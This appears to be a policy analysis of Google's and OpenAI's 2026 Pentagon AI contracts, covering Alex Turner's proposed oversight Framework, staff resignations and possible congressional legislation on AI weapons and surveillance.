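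For most military work, the two agreements probably have about the same effect. If an officer approves 300 model-ranked targets in bulk for strikes by crewed aircraft, OpenAI's limit on weapons doesn't apply, because the aircraft aren't autonomous and a person approves the strikes. Google's sentence might discourage bulk approval, but the Pentagon could call it appropriate oversight. Under both agreements, government lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful.

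OpenAI's claimed safeguards could still make a difference, because its staff might see the officer's requests and its model might refuse them. Altman has been unclear about what would happen then. According to Zvi, Altman said both that OpenAI shouldn't decide what the law allows and that it would refuse unconstitutional orders whatever the Pentagon thought of their legality. OpenAI can't refuse orders on that basis without forming its own view of the law. The first test would be a request that Pentagon lawyers approved and OpenAI's filters blocked, but no such case is public.

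## Could stronger terms have been written, and should a company set them?

Google could have asked for much stronger terms, and one of its researchers drafted some. The Pentagon would almost certainly have rejected that draft, although it had already accepted firmer wording on surveillance from OpenAI. Whether Google should have pushed harder depends partly on whether a company should limit what an elected government may lawfully do.

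### What Google asked for

During the talks, The Information reported that Google had proposed language to prevent the use of its AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight and control. The signed sentence covers the same two uses with the same condition, but its wording may be weaker than Google wanted. Language that prevents a use sounds like a ban, whereas the signed sentence only states that Gemini "should not be used for" it.

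The article doesn't show whether Google proposed "shall not" and let the Pentagon bargain it down to "should not", or proposed "should not" from the start, because "prevent" is the reporter's word and only "appropriate" is in quotation marks. The drafts that Senator Warren requested in July would show which side proposed "should not".

The reference to targeting may also be narrower in the signed text, if the reporter followed Google's draft closely. The article describes Google's proposal as "including targeting", while the signed text reportedly has "including target selection". Targeting usually means the whole process of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

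The Pentagon had agreed to firmer terms before. Zvi writes that Anthropic's contract expressly prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Tillipman relays Anthropic's slightly different description, that its Pentagon contracts never included these as use cases. That can work as a limit too, because a contract that lists the permitted uses doesn't need to ban the others. A lawful-purpose clause lacks this protection because it permits every legal use that the parties didn't think to exclude.

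### Turner's alternative

The most detailed alternative came from Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes drafting 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms before the April signing. He has since published a generic version that any AI supplier could adopt, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. A language model helped him with the legal wording.

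The Framework has one standard on weapons and one on profiling. The weapons standard would keep the company's AI out of any system that selects and attacks targets unless a person has appropriate control over each attack. Google's agreement also uses the word "appropriate", but the Framework defines it. An identifiable, legally accountable person must form an independent judgment about the target, including the risk to civilians. A system fails the standard if it produces too many recommendations, or produces them too fast, for people to evaluate properly, even if someone nominally approves each one.

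An officer who approved 300 of Gemini's targets in an hour would almost certainly fail this test, even if crewed aircraft carried out the strikes, because the standard also applies when the company's AI is only one component of a targeting process. But the standard exempts automated defenses against incoming weapons, so the Navy could use the company's AI in a system like the Phalanx gun.

The profiling standard would bar using the company's AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of individuals, unless investigators had already identified those people for reasons specific to them. It explicitly covers data bought from brokers. A judge would have to approve the analysis for US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and for everyone else on US soil. A Pentagon unit therefore couldn't profile all 400,000 residents of a city and then justify it by pointing to the 200 people Gemini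 flagged, because the AI's own output wouldn't count as a reason for examining someone.

If a customer insisted on an "all lawful use" clause, the company would require access to the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses are lawful. It could then decline any use that did not meet its own standards. In a dispute about the boat strikes, for example, Google's cleared reviewers could have asked to read the Justice Department's secret opinion, though the administration might well have refused.

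The Framework is more flexible about filters. The company could loosen refusals and output filters for legitimate military needs, so an analyst could still get a summary of witness statements about a massacre. But the company would keep the systems it uses to detect violations, along with the technical ability to suspend service within 72 hours. How much it could supply would depend on where the model ran:

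| Where the model runs | What the company could still do | What the customer could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | Monitor use, update safeguards and suspend service | Anything that meets both standards |
| The customer's site, with a live connection to the company | The same, with cleared company staff involved | Anything that meets both standards |
| A network cut off from the company | Decline to renew the model's license after 12 months | Narrow tasks such as translation, with models stripped of targeting and profiling abilities |

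The last row would probably have caused the most trouble. If the Pentagon wanted to run general-purpose Gemini on an isolated installation, the Framework would have required Google to refuse, whatever the Pentagon promised about surveillance and weapons.

### The review body

A seven-member Review Body would check contracts against the two standards. The company's chief scientist would appoint its members: at least four from AI research, two from teams that work on defense or public-sector deals, and one from outside AI research and engineering, such as a lawyer or an ethicist. For any contract that might involve targeting or profiling, the body would have ten business days to issue a finding before the company signed, and it could take ten more.

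The body couldn't block a contract. The chief scientist or chief executive could go ahead despite a negative finding but would have to explain why in writing. A yearly report to the company's AI staff would state how many times this had happened. Six of the seven members could also send an objection to the board of directors, or five if it concerned the weapons standard.

Turner wanted to make the body hard to dismantle quietly. Management would have to give the AI staff 30 days' notice before changing or dissolving it, and disclose any unresolved findings. Employees could ask whether a project they worked on complied with the standards. If management had overridden a negative finding, it couldn't make them stay on the project.

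These rules would restrain the company more than the Pentagon, which would be bound only by the terms Google managed to put in the contract. Even with the Framework in force, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could have signed the April agreement after a few weeks' delay. He would have had to explain the override in writing, have it recorded in an internal report and face awkward questions from staff. Even that would have been a change, since Turner learned of the signing from a Signal group at 11:45 p.m.

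Secrecy could also cause problems. Cleared members would review classified projects and give their colleagues unclassified summaries. The Framework treats these summaries as company documents that the government has no authority to classify, but the Pentagon could dispute this because classified information stays classified when paraphrased.

### What became of the proposal

Turner says experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal. A summary he posted as turntrout credits "a leading military-law expert". He doesn't name any of them, and at least some read earlier drafts, so it's hard to tell how much of their praise applies to the published version.

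Turner hoped that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini, would champion the proposal. More than 250 Google DeepMind employees had signed a petition asking Dean to fight for ethical limits, and Dean had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner suggested that Dean head the Review Body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner then messaged Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. According to Turner, relatively junior staff initially reviewed it, but the senior staff never got back to him. Google signed the agreement a few weeks later.

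This is only Turner's account. Google doesn't seem to have published its own version, and it may have had reasons Turner never heard for setting the proposal aside. Dean and Hassabis may also have argued for better terms in private. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because Turner thinks such a threat would have produced at least one binding safeguard. That guess is shaky, since the Pentagon might have refused binding terms whatever Dean did, and the full contract could contain safeguards that nobody has reported.

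Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his Framework, but argues that Google could then have walked away. His terms went further than those of Anthropic, which had offered to allow surveillance under FISA. Unlike current law, the Framework would have required a judge's approval before AI analyzed Americans' messages that agencies had collected while targeting foreigners.

Google would have had a better chance with a more modest request, such as the "shall not" clause on domestic surveillance that OpenAI had announced eight weeks earlier. The Pentagon might have refused, but it would have had to explain why Google couldn't have what OpenAI got.

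### Google's defense of the agreement

Google defended the agreement without discussing most of its terms. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) attributes a 28 April staff memo to Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs. Walker wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" but didn't directly confirm that the contract existed. Other coverage quotes the "proudly" line without naming its author, so the attribution to Walker is less certain than the memo itself.

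In a public statement printed by the Washington Examiner, Google called API access with "industry-standard practices and terms" a "responsible approach to supporting national security". The terms were industry-standard in a narrow sense, because OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to lawful-use terms for classified work. But those terms became standard after Hegseth demanded them and punished the one company that refused. The Pentagon's terms were unusually generous compared with those for Google's ordinary customers, who have to accept a list of prohibited uses.

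Google could also argue that refusing would have exposed it to serious legal and business risks, as Nolan points out. This is probably its best argument for signing a lawful-purpose clause, but it doesn't explain why Google accepted weaker wording on surveillance than OpenAI had. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that on the available evidence Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

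If the Pentagon shares the "consensus" on human oversight that Google cites in its statement, a binding ban on unsupervised uses should barely restrict what it plans to do. The Pentagon objects to letting a supplier have a say, even over uses it doesn't plan. That position is coherent, but it leaves nobody outside the government able to hold the Pentagon to the consensus.

### Should a supplier set limits at all?

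The argument that elected officials should decide doesn't depend on trusting the Trump administration. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026), a Harvard law student, supports both of Anthropic's limits on Claude and calls the company's designation as a supply-chain risk an abuse of power. But Gantt objects that nobody elected Anthropic's leaders. When they attach policy conditions to a defense contract, they choose for almost 350 million Americans, who can't remove those leaders.

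Gantt also thinks that limits set by company contracts weaken the pressure for limits set by law. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about what the administration wanted to do with AI, and Congress would have had less reason to act. Gantt cites the 1970s, when a Senate investigation exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, the public reacted, and Congress passed FISA. A contract that restrained the agencies out of public view might have prevented some abuses, but it might also have prevented the scandal that led to the law.

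Suppliers often limit how their products are used, as Gantt accepts, and declining to sell something for a purpose does not forbid that purpose. If Google had refused to let the Pentagon use Gemini to profile Americans, the Pentagon could still have looked for another company's model or built its own. Such a refusal would come much closer to making public policy if it came from a company with no competitors, but Google had competitors.

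Competition does make refusal less effective. Tillipman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling staff that at least one other company, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." When Google left Project Maven in 2019, Palantir took over the work. But competition also weakens the democratic objection, because one company's refusal hardly overrides the voters if the government can easily get the same service elsewhere.

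Gantt's concern about what voters know seems to support publishing contracts more than leaving limits out of them. Google's agreement contains no clearly binding limit on surveillance or weapons, as far as anyone has reported, yet the public still knows very little about it. A published ban would have told voters more, and it could have prompted a debate in Congress about its merits.

### How Google's own commitments changed

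Google's record supports Gantt's complaint that company promises are brittle. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the agreement barred the use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes", according to a statement by Hassabis that Turner quotes. Google later took on Project Maven, but gave it up after its staff revolted in 2018.

After the revolt, Google published AI Principles in which it promised to keep its AI out of weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help injure them, and out of surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In the same year, DeepMind, Dean and Hassabis pledged not to participate in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

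On 4 February 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles and announced the change in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Turner notes that Hassabis still told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". The text had clearly changed, though Hassabis may have meant that Google's values had not. By Turner's account, Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. It can't make that judgment for each use of Gemini on a classified network if it doesn't know what the uses are.

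The 2018 principles might not have blocked the April agreement. Google could have argued that Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose isn't to injure anyone. But a ranked list of people to bomb directly facilitates injury, so Google would have struggled to reconcile the principles with a lawful-purpose clause that allowed such lists. It would at least have had to defend its interpretation to employees who could quote the principles.

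A contract is somewhat more durable than a statement of principles because one side can't rewrite it alone. If Google had secured a binding ban in April, it would have needed the Pentagon's agreement to remove the ban. But the Pentagon would presumably have been happy to agree, and the two could have made the change in secret.

### The resignations of 2026

At least three Google employees have publicly linked their resignations to the company's work with the Pentagon. The agreement was the main reason Turner left on 9 June. He wrote that once Google signed, he "just couldn't do any more work". He hadn't joined another AI company when he published his account.

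René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, announced his resignation in the same month. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that he considered the decision "unavoidable". Mayrhofer described himself as a pacifist who would not work for "militaries engaging in offensive warfare", according to Business Today (2026). Besides objecting to the Pentagon deal, he accused management of abandoning its carbon-neutrality goals and making major decisions without internal debate, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. He was due to serve his notice until 31 August.

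Sofia Liguori, the Google DeepMind engineer who had signed the employees' letter, stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and vacation, and resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently through the grid. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she objected to Google's military contracts with both the United States and Israel. In her resignation letter, she also called the race to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea", so her disagreement with Google went well beyond the April terms.

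Reports conflict on whether Andreas Kirsch, a Google DeepMind researcher who said he was "ashamed" of the agreement, has left the company. Business Today reported in June that he had cited a similar reason for leaving, but Turner later described him as a current employee. The total number of departures is also unclear. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

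Dean's departure is much weaker evidence of a protest. On 5 August, Google announced that he was leaving after 27 years to cofound Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Pichai told staff that Dean wanted "to try something new". Dean told The New York Times that working outside a public company would allow decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports both explanations, and neither refers to the Pentagon.

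Turner welcomed the news and wrote that Dean had now honored his 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected the departure to the agreement. Dean also appears to have left on good terms, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its cloud computing. No known statement of his shows that private misgivings about the Pentagon led him to leave, though he may have had them.

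Dean's exit also shows a risk in Turner's design, which gave the chief scientist the power to appoint the Review Body. If Google had adopted the Framework in April, it would have lost that official within four months. Turner had planned for this by having the body's chair inherit the chief scientist's powers, but Google would have had to rely on that arrangement very early.

### What Congress could do

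Turner and Gantt disagree about how much a company should do, but both want Congress to legislate. Under Turner's Framework, the company could drop either standard if Congress passed a law that was at least as strict and independently enforced. Responding to OpenAI's deal, the EFF, a digital rights group, argued that secret agreements and technical assurances "have never been enough to rein in surveillance agencies".

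A law would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used. If Congress banned a use, the lawful-purpose clause wouldn't cover it, and Google wouldn't need to prove that "should not" means "shall not".

The main legislation on weapons is the annual defense bill, which the House and Senate were still negotiating on 18 November. The Senate committee's draft would give operators the means to stop an autonomous weapon but doesn't specify how carefully they must consider each target.

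Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to fill part of that gap with a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. According to Axios, the group argues that an operator without at least a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. A minimum like this would be easy to write into law and to check in a weapon's records, but five seconds is a low bar. The officer with an hour to approve 300 targets would meet it, with 12 seconds for each. A rule about what the officer must examine would be stronger, though harder to enforce.

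The same group wants Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. The Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, has pushed for more transparency about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon and for better testing before deployment. Even if Congress set no new limits on use, transparency would help because lawmakers can't easily judge whether the terms of Google's agreement are adequate without reading them.

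The most relevant surveillance proposal is the bill to close the data broker loophole. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate didn't. Congress could revive it as part of a Section 702 renewal, though by 18 November negotiators hadn't decided whether to put a renewal in the defense bill.

The wording of a law would matter as much as the wording of the contract. If Congress only required "appropriate" oversight of surveillance, Pentagon lawyers would again be the first to decide what that meant. Congress could instead require a judge's approval before an agency buys a city's location records and has Gemini analyze them, so someone outside the Pentagon would have to agree before the profiling began.
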